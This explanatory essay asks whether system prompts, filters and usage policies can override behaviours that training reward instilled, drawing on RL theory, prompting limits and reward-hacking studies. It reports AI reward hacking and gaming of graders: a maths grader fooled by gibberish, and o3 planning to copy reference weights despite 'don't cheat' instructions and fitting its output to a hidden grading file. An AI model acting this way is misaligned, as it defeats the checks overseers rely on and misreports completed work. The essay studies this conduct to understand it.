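# Whether system prompts and usage policies can change behaviour that training reward produced

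## What system prompts, usage policies and training rewards each act on

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine which token is likely to follow any given text. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the company that made the model, or a developer who builds a product on it, can shape what it writes only through *deployment-level controls*: instructions placed before the conversation, filters on inputs and outputs, and rules for account holders.

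Companies sometimes use system prompts or usage policies to counter the results of their own training. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that in April 2026 people noticed an instruction to the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls". During training, OpenAI had accidentally rewarded mentions of such creatures, which became a habit, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The instruction presumably makes goblins appear less often, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is much less clear whether such an instruction alters what a model is disposed to do, or only what it outputs while the instruction is in force.

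### How training produces a behaviour

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name, then continues with governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences.

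Those later stages are forms of *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on example prompts paired with good responses and learns the question-and-answer format. About 10,000 examples were enough in the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most here, needs a way to score responses. For arithmetic a program that checks the answer will do. No program can check whether a reply was kind or clear, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people would prefer. They show people two responses to the same prompt, record the choice, and fit the reward model so that its scores reproduce the choices. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$, given prompt $x$, is

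$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a big lead means near certainty. Whatever gives the score, whether a program, a person or a reward model, is the *grader*, and the score is the *reward*.

One step of reinforcement learning then goes as follows. The model receives a prompt and writes several responses, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's own training in almost exactly these terms. In symbols, and in a simplified form of the rule that Lambert gives, the change to the weights $\theta$ is

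$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Moving the weights along the gradient term makes $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ is how far $y$ scored above or below the average, so a negative $A$ moves the weights the other way.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its state before reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, accordingly describe the process as shifting probability among outputs the pretrained model could already produce. They rewarded models for producing one particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned to produce the quotation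 after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. With all-or-nothing scoring, the model must already produce a behaviour occasionally before reward can reinforce it. A grader that gives partial credit, though, can teach behaviour that was almost absent before.

### What the reward reinforces besides the task

The grader in this setup scores a whole response, and the update then applies to every token in it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He complained that if a model tries several wrong approaches to a maths problem but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the wrong approaches too.

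In an invented example, the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the grader is a program that gives 1 for 102 and 0 for anything else. The model writes four responses. Two open with "Great question!" and arrive at 102. The other two go straight to an answer, one giving 102 and the other 112. The average score is 0.75, and subtracting it from each score gives each correct response an advantage of +0.25 and the incorrect one −0.75. The advantages of the two "Great question!" responses total +0.5, and those of the two plain responses total −0.5. The training step therefore makes 102 more likely, as intended, but it also makes "Great question!" more likely, even though the grader checks only the answer.

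In a single training step, a feature of a response can coincide with a high score by luck, but over thousands of prompts these coincidences mostly cancel out. They don't cancel when the feature and the score are linked for a reason. One reason is that the grader likes the feature. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that people who rate responses tend to prefer well-organised prose, so training on their ratings favours headers, lists and bold type. Another is that the feature tends to accompany good work. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model's internal representations through reinforcement learning on mathematics. It found that training mainly raised the frequency of a small set of formatting tokens, such as step breaks and the marks that set off an answer, and did little to reshape the content of the problems. The mismatch is mild here, since laying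 out steps may well help a model reach the answer, but the result still shows that training can strengthen something very different from what an observer would say it was for.

*Sycophancy* is flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. It occurs when the side feature is agreeableness and the grader is a person, or a reward model fitted to people's choices. Lambert traces it to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate. OpenAI suspected a similar cause when an update to GPT-4o turned flattering in April 2025, after the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

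In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Karpathy described a training run in which another language model graded solutions to maths problems. The scores suddenly rose to perfect. When the researchers read the solutions, they found a few sensible steps followed by "dhdhdhdh", a string unlike anything in the grading model's training data, to which it happened to give full marks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

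Training produces skills, verbal tics and tricks for fooling the grader through the same kind of weight update, with no label to show a later developer which of them were intended.

### Where each control acts

A *system prompt* is text placed before the user's message that tells the model how to behave; OpenAI calls one kind a developer prompt. Software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier replies into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins, and the model continues the sequence. Lambert gives the example of an instruction to answer everything in the style of a pirate. The more ordinary uses, according to Lambert, are to supply context such as the date and "to patch behaviors". In the notation above, the system prompt is part of $x$ and does not change $\theta$.

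A system prompt is easy to edit or leave out. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, partly to encourage behaviours such as discussing topics factually, and the company revises it from time to time. The revisions do not apply to the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the models.

A model follows the instructions in its prompt largely because training made that likely too. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, states that OpenAI trains its models towards those principles, but concedes that the models on the market "do not yet fully reflect" them. One of the principles is a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as covering the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When a system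 prompt bans a habit that training rewarded, the habit and the tendency to follow the ban both come from training and depend on the same weights, and either may prevail in a given conversation.

A *filter* is a separate program that checks the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's response before the user sees it. A filter on responses can block every mention of goblins from reaching the user while the model keeps producing them as often as before.

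A *usage policy* is the set of rules, including terms of service, that a company sets for the people who use its model. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* repeats the Spec's description of OpenAI's policies, which set out how the company expects people to use ChatGPT and the API. A user who has read the rules may ask for different things, and a company may close the account of one who ignores them. But the policy doesn't change the model's response to a given prompt unless somebody puts the policy's text, or something derived from it, into a prompt, a filter or the training data.

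Because system prompts, usage policies and training rewards can all affect a response, a user who sees an odd one usually can't tell which of them produced it. Lambert discusses chat models in 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, as if the process were alive. Many people blamed reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the refusals also reflected deployment settings such as the system prompt, and that developers' choices about training data had set the balance between caution and usefulness. Lambert adds that the accepted remedy is to change the training data.

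### Three things that "changing behaviour" can mean

Much of the disagreement about whether prompts "really" change a model comes from people using the same phrase for different things.

Changing a model's behaviour can mean changing its weights from $\theta$ to some other $\theta'$. Training does this, but a system prompt by definition can't, and neither can a filter or a usage policy.

Changing behaviour can also mean *changing the output in this context*. The claim is then only that $\pi_\theta(y \mid s, u)$ differs from $\pi_\theta(y \mid u)$ for the $u$ at hand, where $s$ is the system prompt and $u$ is the rest of the conversation. This happens, for example, when a system prompt tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate and it does.

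The dispute is about whether the prohibition can change how the model responds across all contexts. Suppose the maker keeps the prohibition $s$ at the top of every conversation while $u$ varies as widely as users make it, including long conversations, other languages, tasks the prohibition's writer never thought of, and people who argue back. The model may behave throughout as if it had never acquired the habit. Or it may drop the forbidden words in the cases the instruction plainly covers, but keep the habit elsewhere or return to it in other words.

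With $\theta$ fixed, the mapping from inputs to outputs is also fixed, so in a strict sense no prompt changes a disposition. But a prompt can still matter in different ways, as a thermostat shows. Turning down the dial shuts off the heating and lowers the temperature the room settles at in any weather, though the wiring stays the same. Putting a lamp next to the sensor also shuts off the heating without changing the wiring, but the target temperature stays where it was and the room gets cold. A system prompt might change the target, like the dial, or only the sensor's reading, like the lamp, and which it does may well differ between behaviours.

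How much an instruction can change may depend on what the reward produced. A *trained habit* is a behaviour that reward made likely and that serves no further aim of the model. If "Great question!" is a habit, an instruction that reliably removes the phrase has removed nearly everything there was to remove. A *learned objective* is an outcome the model is disposed to bring about across situations. If an instruction blocks one output of a model with such an objective, the model may pursue the same outcome another way. The learned objective that worries researchers most is *reward-seeking*, in which the model acts on beliefs about what the grader will reward. Theorists disagree about whether training tends to produce habits or objectives, and a model's outputs alone may not show which it has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026)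 describes a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. As long as the coin stays there, a program that seeks the coin behaves the same as one that just runs right.

That ambiguity limits what any single kind of evidence can establish. Theory can be used to predict where an instruction should fail, starting from a simple premise such as the one in *Physics of RL* that any pattern of reasoning that goes along with high reward will grow during training, but not how often a particular model will fail there. Tests that vary only the instructions hold the weights constant, so any difference in output beyond sampling noise is due to the instructions. However, these tests cover only the contexts somebody thought to try, and the experimenter often doesn't know what the model's training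 rewarded. In fine-tuning experiments, researchers know what was rewarded because they supply the reward themselves, and they can test the model under prompts it never trained with, but their models and tasks are usually smaller and more artificial than commercial ones. Attempts to measure the objective itself, like the one by Højmark and colleagues, aim to distinguish models that produce the same outputs for different reasons. This distinction matters most and is the hardest to check. Cases from deployed products involve real models and real users, but companies in a hurry tend to change several things at once and publish only their own accounts. Written policies are evidence of what companies asked of users and models, and of when they thought asking would be enough.

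## What theory predicts when an instruction opposes a trained behaviour

Suppose training has made a behaviour common, and a developer then adds a *prohibition prompt*, a system prompt or other instruction that forbids it. For an idealised training run, a standard formula gives a definite number for how much of the behaviour should remain, which depends on what the model learned from the reward.

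### Reward multiplies the odds

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse reward training with the usual penalty for drift. With the prompt $x$ written in, as Clay and colleagues write it, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model has drifted from $\pi_0$. It is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained model and its probability under $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of drift, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_0$ and reduces the influence of the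 reward.

The model that maximises $J$ has a simple form:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The trained probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which rewrites $J$ in terms of $\pi_*$ as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the weights, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $J$ is highest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_*$. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

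For a single behaviour the formula is easier to use as odds. If responses that show the behaviour all score $\Delta$ more than responses that don't, then $Z$ cancels and

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose a hypothetical behaviour appears in 1% of the starting model's responses, which is odds of 1:99. If the reward gap $\Delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta} = e^5$, or about 148. The odds become roughly 1.5 to 1, a rate of 60%. If a prompt prohibiting the behaviour then divides the odds by 20, the rate falls to 7%. Removing the prompt returns the rate to 60%, because the prompt did not change the weights.

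In the starting model, the same prompt would have cut the rate from 1% to 0.05%. The prompt divides the odds of the behaviour by the same factor before and after training, but with the prompt in place, the rate is about 140 times as high after training as before. To return the trained model to the original 1%, a developer would need a prompt that divides the odds by 148.

These figures are highly sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the rate is 99.6% without the prompt and 92% with it. At $\beta = 0.4$, the rate is 11% without the prompt and 0.6% with it. The same sentence in a system prompt could therefore seem decisive for one model and useless for another. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, so no finite factor makes any difference.

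Unlike a prompt that only divides the odds, a filter can reduce a behaviour's rate to zero. Korbak and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never curse. The target distribution gives curses zero probability and keeps all other replies in their original proportions. Fine-tuning can approximate that target, and so can a program that discards any reply containing a curse and asks the unchanged model for another. In the running example, where the unprompted rate is 60%, such a filter would need an average of 2.5 attempts per accepted reply. The filter has to recognise the behaviour, however, which is easy for curse words and much harder for flattery.

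### Three accounts of what the model learned

Strictly, the formula applies only to the prompts used in training. Developers often write a prohibition later, after someone has noticed the problem, and the formula doesn't settle what a model will do with a prompt it never trained on. To get a prediction, write the log odds of the behaviour under a system prompt $s$ as

$$\log \text{odds}_{\text{after}}(s) = \log \text{odds}_{\text{before}}(s) + \hat\Delta(s)/\beta$$

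where $\hat\Delta(s)$ is the reward gap that the trained model acts as if it faced. The 7% above came from assuming that $\hat\Delta(s)$ is 1 whatever $s$ contains. Other assumptions are possible, and they correspond to different accounts of what training produced.

If the behaviour is a trained habit, the reward term is the same for every prompt. The prohibition still opposes the habit as strongly as it always did, and the predicted rate of the behaviour is 7%.

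If the model is reward-seeking, the prompt affects its behaviour by changing what it expects the grader to reward. Suppose a grader who enforces the prohibition would take off a point for the behaviour, while one who ignores it would add a point as before. If the model thinks there is a one in four chance of enforcement, the expected gap is 0.5 points. The multiplier then falls from 148 to about 12, and the rate under the prohibition is 0.6%. The rate would be 7% if the model were sure that the grader ignores the rule, and about one in 300,000 responses if it were sure that the grader enforces it.

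The third possibility is that the model learned to follow instructions, and showed the behaviour in training because the prompts asked for it or seemed to. In that case the model takes its goal from the prompt, so a prohibition changes the gap from +1 to −1 regardless of who is grading, and the rate is again about one in 300,000.

| What training produced | Bare prohibition | Prohibition plus "the grader enforces this" | Prohibition plus "the grader ignores this" | Prompt removed |
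|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | 7% | about 7% | about 7% | 60% |
| Reward-seeking | between 7% and almost none, depending on what the model expects of the grader | almost none | 7% | 60%, if the model still expects a reward for the behaviour |
| Aim of following instructions | almost none | almost none | almost none | 60% if the user's request still seems to call for the behaviour, 1% if it is neutral |

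Removing the prompt is the least informative test in the table. Every account has to reproduce the 60% rate that people first observed, so a behaviour's return after someone deletes a prohibition confirms that the weights are unchanged but does little to distinguish the accounts. Adding a bare prohibition is somewhat more informative, but a rate of 7% fits both a habit and a reward-seeking model that expects nobody to check. Researchers can distinguish those two by keeping the prohibition fixed, changing only the information about grading, and seeing whether the rate changes.

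That test also has problems. A sentence about grading may make a model more careful in general, so even a habit might shift a little. More seriously, the model may not take the sentence at face value. Højmark and colleagues decided against stating grader preferences in the prompt because a model would probably disbelieve the odder ones, and because a capable model might recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. If behaviour doesn't change when a model is told about the grader, the behaviour could therefore be a habit, or the model could be seeking reward but not believe what it was told.

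Obedience is also ambiguous, because a model may follow an instruction for its own sake or because it expects graders to reward it for doing so. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, a model decides to side with users over the grader and says it is doing so because graders will reward it. The two explanations can be told apart only when the instruction conflicts with the expected reward and the model hasn't guessed that the conflict is staged.

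### Habits or reward-seeking?

Researchers disagree about which row of the table describes current models. People who think these models act mostly from habit often start from Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward shapes a model during training, but nothing guarantees that the finished model will pursue reward or even represent it. Højmark and colleagues accept this. They cite Turner for the possibility that a model reliably takes high-reward actions without any notion of reward, and they don't count such a model as reward-seeking.

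One way to tell whether a behaviour is a habit or a means to a goal is to change the facts that once made it earn reward and see whether it continues, as a habit would. Verbal tics look like habits by this standard. A user tells the model that a certain phrase is grating, and the model agrees, accurately explains why, and uses the phrase again two replies later. If the model were using the phrase to please the user, or a grader who stands in for the user, it should have stopped after the complaint. This is everyday experience and not a controlled measurement, but it is hard to explain if tics are reward-seeking.

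Many requests, such as for advice on how to organise a program, have no predefined correct answer. A model that always tried to work out how its answer would be scored would waste effort on these requests, because there are no scoring criteria to find. Models still give good advice on them, so any reward-seeking they have can't be at full strength in every context.

The opposing case is that training selects for working out what the grader wants, because that strategy works in nearly all training environments, while a particular trick works in only one. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that the longer reinforcement learning goes on, the more likely a model is to discover the general strategy and rely on it. They also argue that it would be hard to remove through training. When a model has learned to follow the wrong cue, the usual fix is to add cases where the cue and the real goal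 diverge. A reward-seeking model passes those cases too, because it does whatever they reward.

Some observed behaviour is also too specific to be a habit. Højmark and colleagues show a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model inserting irrelevant string-handling code into its answer because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for it. Earlier rewards could not have trained that particular response to that particular file, so the model had to find out what the grader checked for and then supply it. The researchers chose the example by hand, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

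The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input. In their example, a model falls back on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reasons explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. Someone who thinks that tics are habits can accept all of that. The camps still disagree about how far the reasoning about graders extends into everyday use, and whether the boundary will hold. It may not, because although a habit with one crude trigger is easy to tell from the pursuit of reward, a large collection of habits whose triggers depend on fine details of the context starts to look much like that pursuit. More varied training presumably makes the triggers finer.

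If models do behave differently in exam-like settings, the wording of a prohibition has a drawback that the simple formula leaves out. "You will lose marks for doing X" may suppress X in a reward-seeking model better than "Don't do X" would, but it may also make the conversation look more like a graded exercise and so encourage other kinds of mark-chasing that the prompt doesn't forbid.

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic set out a different theory, the *persona selection model*, in February 2026. In this theory, pretraining teaches a model to write as many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A prohibition would then work to the extent that the assistant character would respect it, so the prediction for a conscientious character is close to the bottom row of the table. The theory is harder to apply to a statement about grading. A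 conscientious assistant would still follow a rule after being told that nobody enforces it, while a character like a student cramming for an exam might not, and it is unclear in advance which of the two a long run of graded tasks would select.

### Formal limits on what a prompt can do

Separate from this dispute, mathematical results describe what any text can do to a *transformer*, the network design that current language models use, when its weights are fixed. Some of these results are more favourable to prohibition prompts than their titles suggest.

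Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked at attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in the text. For position $i$, an attention layer takes a weighted average over the positions $j$ it can see, with weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. Adding a prefix at position 0 takes up some of that weight, and the rest shrinks in proportion:

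$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0})$$

If an attention layer gives one word of the user's message twice the weight of another, it still does after a prefix is added. The layer's output becomes a blend of its output without the prefix and a fixed vector that depends only on the prefix. So within a single layer, a prefix can push the output in a set direction but can't change the relative weights of the words in the message. Fine-tuning can change both.

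Petrov and colleagues proved this for *prefix-tuning*, in which an algorithm directly sets the numbers at the prefix positions in every layer. Any text prompt corresponds to some such prefix, so a text prompt can't do anything that prefix-tuning can't.

They then tested the consequences on very small models. One had learned to sort digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning achieved 0%. Another model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two) with no indication of which one to do, and picked among them at random. A prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a larger model with the same four skills, a prefix also produced a new combination, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. Prefix-tuning achieved only 1% on a task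 that required counting repeated digits, which the model had never learned to do.

A prohibition mostly requires a model to choose among things it can already do, and prompts are effective at changing such choices in these experiments. If a model hacks tests but also knows how to write the honest solution, a prompt can lead it to write that solution instead. But if the model has only ever passed a certain kind of test by reward hacking, an instruction won't give it the missing skill, and at best it will fail the test honestly.

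*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reaches a similar limit by treating the prompt as evidence. For example, a model trained to predict flips of coins with any bias from 0 to 1 can't be prompted to expect coins with exactly two possible biases, because any run of flips in the prompt makes it more confident about a single bias. Even prompts made of freely chosen numbers instead of words failed to do this. Adjusting the weights is much more flexible because it changes how the model updates on what it reads. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had earlier proved a similar limit for transformers with a single layer.

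Other results suggest that prompts can do more than these limits imply. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, argue that a suitable prefix can, in principle, make a fixed transformer approximate a very wide class of functions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, explain that such results don't contradict the limits because they use specially constructed transformers or prefixes made of arbitrary numbers. Neither is available to a developer who writes English sentences for a commercial model. Depth also loosens the limits somewhat, since a prefix that shifts the output of one layer can change the attention pattern in the next.

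For ordinary text prompts, Yu and colleagues prove that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's average effect per token shrinks towards zero. The prompt may strongly influence the beginning of the answer, but it makes up a shrinking share of the text the model can attend to as the answer grows. In the running example, if the prohibition has lost half its strength on the log scale late in a long coding session, it divides the odds by about 4.5 instead of 20, and the rate rises from 7% to 25%. The theorem shows only that this fading begins at some length, and doesn't give that length for any real model. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, which suggests repeating a rule during a long task. Making the prompt far longer than the answer doesn't help, because they also prove that the model then tends to give the same answer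 to different questions.

Yu and colleagues also find that the number of test cases needed to know that a prompt works in general must grow in line with the prompt's length. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their bound is about 477,000 examples to be 95% sure that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. This bound covers the worst case, in which someone has searched all possible prompts for the one that did best on the examples. A rule written before anyone looks at the test cases needs far fewer examples. But developers do revise prohibitions until the known failures disappear, and a prompt written that way can easily work on those cases and few others.

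### Behaviours that keep some probability

A prohibition also has to compete with everything else in the conversation. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent a model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with weight $\alpha$ and a well-behaved one with weight $1-\alpha$. Each sentence in the prompt is evidence about which source is writing. If a typical bad sentence is $e^\kappa$ times likelier to come from the ill-behaved source, then $n$ of them multiply that source's odds by $e^{\kappa n}$. (Wolf and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but it has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) However small $\alpha$ is, enough bad sentences will overcome it. They prove that a prompt of

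$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to make the whole model behave as badly as the ill-behaved source, to within $\epsilon$.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, this length is short even when the ill-behaved source has a tiny weight. With a weight $\alpha$ of two in a billion, $\kappa = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the result is 2.6 sentences. Those values of $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models. They also fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the bad side of agreeableness and fed its sentences to the original model, which began to behave the same way after about three.

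A preset prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the number of sentences an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In the experiment, it added about one sentence. Generating many responses and keeping the best-behaved one helps even less. With $\kappa = 10$, choosing from a thousand responses adds 0.7 of a sentence to the bound.

These theorems concern attackers who write the worst possible prompt, which most users don't do. They also assume that the ill-behaved source in the mixture stays ill-behaved under every prompt, including one that forbids the behaviour. This is close to what the habit account claims about a trained behaviour. If training instead produced a real aim of following instructions, there might be no such source, and the proofs wouldn't apply. The theorems therefore can't show that prohibitions must fail, because they assume that part of the model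 stays ill-behaved despite them.

In the mixture picture, removing a prompt does not necessarily remove its effect. Wolf and colleagues note that a model's own replies become part of the text it conditions on, so an early refusal makes later refusals more likely. If a developer deletes a prohibition halfway through a conversation, the compliant replies it produced remain in the text and continue to make compliance with the prohibition more likely. The 60% in the table is the rate for a fresh conversation. By the same reasoning, one early violation makes further violations more likely even while the prohibition stays in place.

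### Where the simple model fails

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion and the network could represent the answer exactly, but real runs stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicitly penalising drift often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance. When a run is stopped this way, there may be no single $\beta$ to put into the formula. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why, in experiments, average reward rises roughly with the square root of the drift.

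The formula also doesn't account for the fact that reward can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in training, which Clay and colleagues showed with their film quotation. They also found that training on random rewards changes models, although the formula predicts no change because a random reward favours no response over any other. The effect depends on the training prompts. With a narrow set of mathematics problems, training on random rewards can reinforce answers the model already favoured, while with a broad set it makes outputs more random and damages the model's abilities.

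For prohibitions, the most serious failure is that training can weaken the prompt's effect. The worked example assumed that the prohibition cuts the odds of the behaviour by a factor of 20 both before and after training, but nothing guarantees this. In a two-number simplification, the log odds of the behaviour are $a$ with no prohibition and $a - b$ with one. At the start, $a$ is about −4.6, for odds of 1:99, and $b$ is about 3, for a factor of 20. Training might then include the prohibition in every prompt while the grader rewards the behaviour anyway. In that case, whenever the model breaks the rule and scores well, the update can make that response more likely by raising $a$ or by lowering $b$. The standard update does both by equal amounts.

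If training adds 5 to the log odds in this way, each number contributes 2.5. The rate is 7% with the prohibition, as before, but only 11% without it. The prompt now divides the odds by just 1.6, because half of what the model learned was to disregard it. Both versions of the model match the formula perfectly on the training prompts, and anyone who saw only the 7% couldn't tell them apart. The difference shows up later if a further round of training without the prohibition raises the unprompted rate to 60%, because restoring the prohibition then lowers the rate only to 48%.

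Real networks have billions of weights and no single number for obedience to a rule, so how the learning divides has to be measured. The effect can also go the other way, since rewarding a model for obeying prohibitions would raise $b$. There is some evidence that training changes how strongly text affects a behaviour. Wolf and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a pretrained model and on one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and estimated that $\kappa$ was five times larger in the second. Training seemed to have made the bad behaviour rarer, but also to have increased the effect of each bad sentence in the prompt. Their estimate relies on fine-tuned copies as stand-ins for the two sources, and they offer the explanation only as a conjecture. If it's right, the factor of 20 applies only to one prompt combined with one set of weights, and a developer who retrains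 the model has to measure it again.

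## Tests that change only the instructions

The simplest way to measure how much a prohibition reduces a behaviour is to give one model the same task many times, include the prohibition in only some of the runs, and compare how often the behaviour appears with and without it. Most tests so far concern reward hacking, which suits this method because a program or a second model can usually check whether the model cheated on the task.

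A test that changes only the instructions can show their effect on trained behaviour only if training produced the behaviour, and outsiders can't inspect a company's training runs. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, provide some evidence of a link between training and exploiting loopholes. They built eight tasks with loopholes. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a customer service bot can leave out the link to a rating form when the customer is angry. They then compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four exploited the loopholes more often afterwards, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks, which such training uses heavily, and 43% on the others. Part of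 the increase may reflect greater skill, since the earlier versions sometimes made too little progress on a task to cheat.

### Telling o3 not to cheat

In June 2025, METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* an attempt to stop OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from cheating on one task. The task was to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster, and a score counted only if the resulting weights were close to a reference model's. The easy way to cheat was to copy the reference model's weights and skip the training.

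METR added four instructions to the task, one at a time, and ran o3 20 times with each. It counted a run as reward hacking if the model's first response set out a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible effect", and most runs still contained the hack. The other instruction presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 planned to cheat in 14 of those 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. None of the instructions came close to eliminating the behaviour, but the test could have missed a moderate reduction.

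Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the cheating. When METR showed o3 one of its own cheating plans from a different task and asked whether it adhered to the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said its actions were what the user wanted.

Later that year, a participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the script task with o3 and had GPT-5 judge whether each run was an honest attempt. o3 cheated in all ten runs. The participant then added a sentence telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model and had to train its own, but this made no difference. When the participant replaced that sentence with "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", o3 cheated in three of ten runs and tried real ways of speeding up the training in the other seven.

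Of the three accounts of what reward teaches, this pattern fits reward-seeking best. Stating the rule had no effect, but saying what would happen to the entry had a large one. A model acting from habit should have ignored both sentences, and a model that aimed to follow instructions should have obeyed the plain rule. The BlueDot participant similarly guessed that the threat moved o3 from winning by any means to winning under enforced rules. A reader replied that warnings of bad consequences had also worked best in separate tests for blackmail.

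With ten runs per wording, luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the threat had no effect, a split as lopsided as ten and three would occur about three times in a thousand. The rate under the threat could still be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. A bigger weakness is that the comparison used only one threat and one task. More runs would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show whether a differently worded threat works as well. The threat also mentions cheating while the plain rule doesn't, so the two differ in more than enforcement. The mention of cheating could explain the result, though METR's result makes that less likely, since "don't cheat" barely mattered there.

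A further version of the task complicates these results. It was one of four small tests from 2025, and it reduced the task to a single question with the relevant files pasted in. With no extra instruction, o3 cheated in 98% of runs. It still cheated in nearly all runs when the prompt told it not to cheat, or told it not to copy the weights or modify the scoring function. The rate fell only when the prompt told it not to bypass the task, "for example by copying reference solution". That instruction is close to the sentence that made no difference in the BlueDot runs, and there is no obvious reason why only one of them worked.

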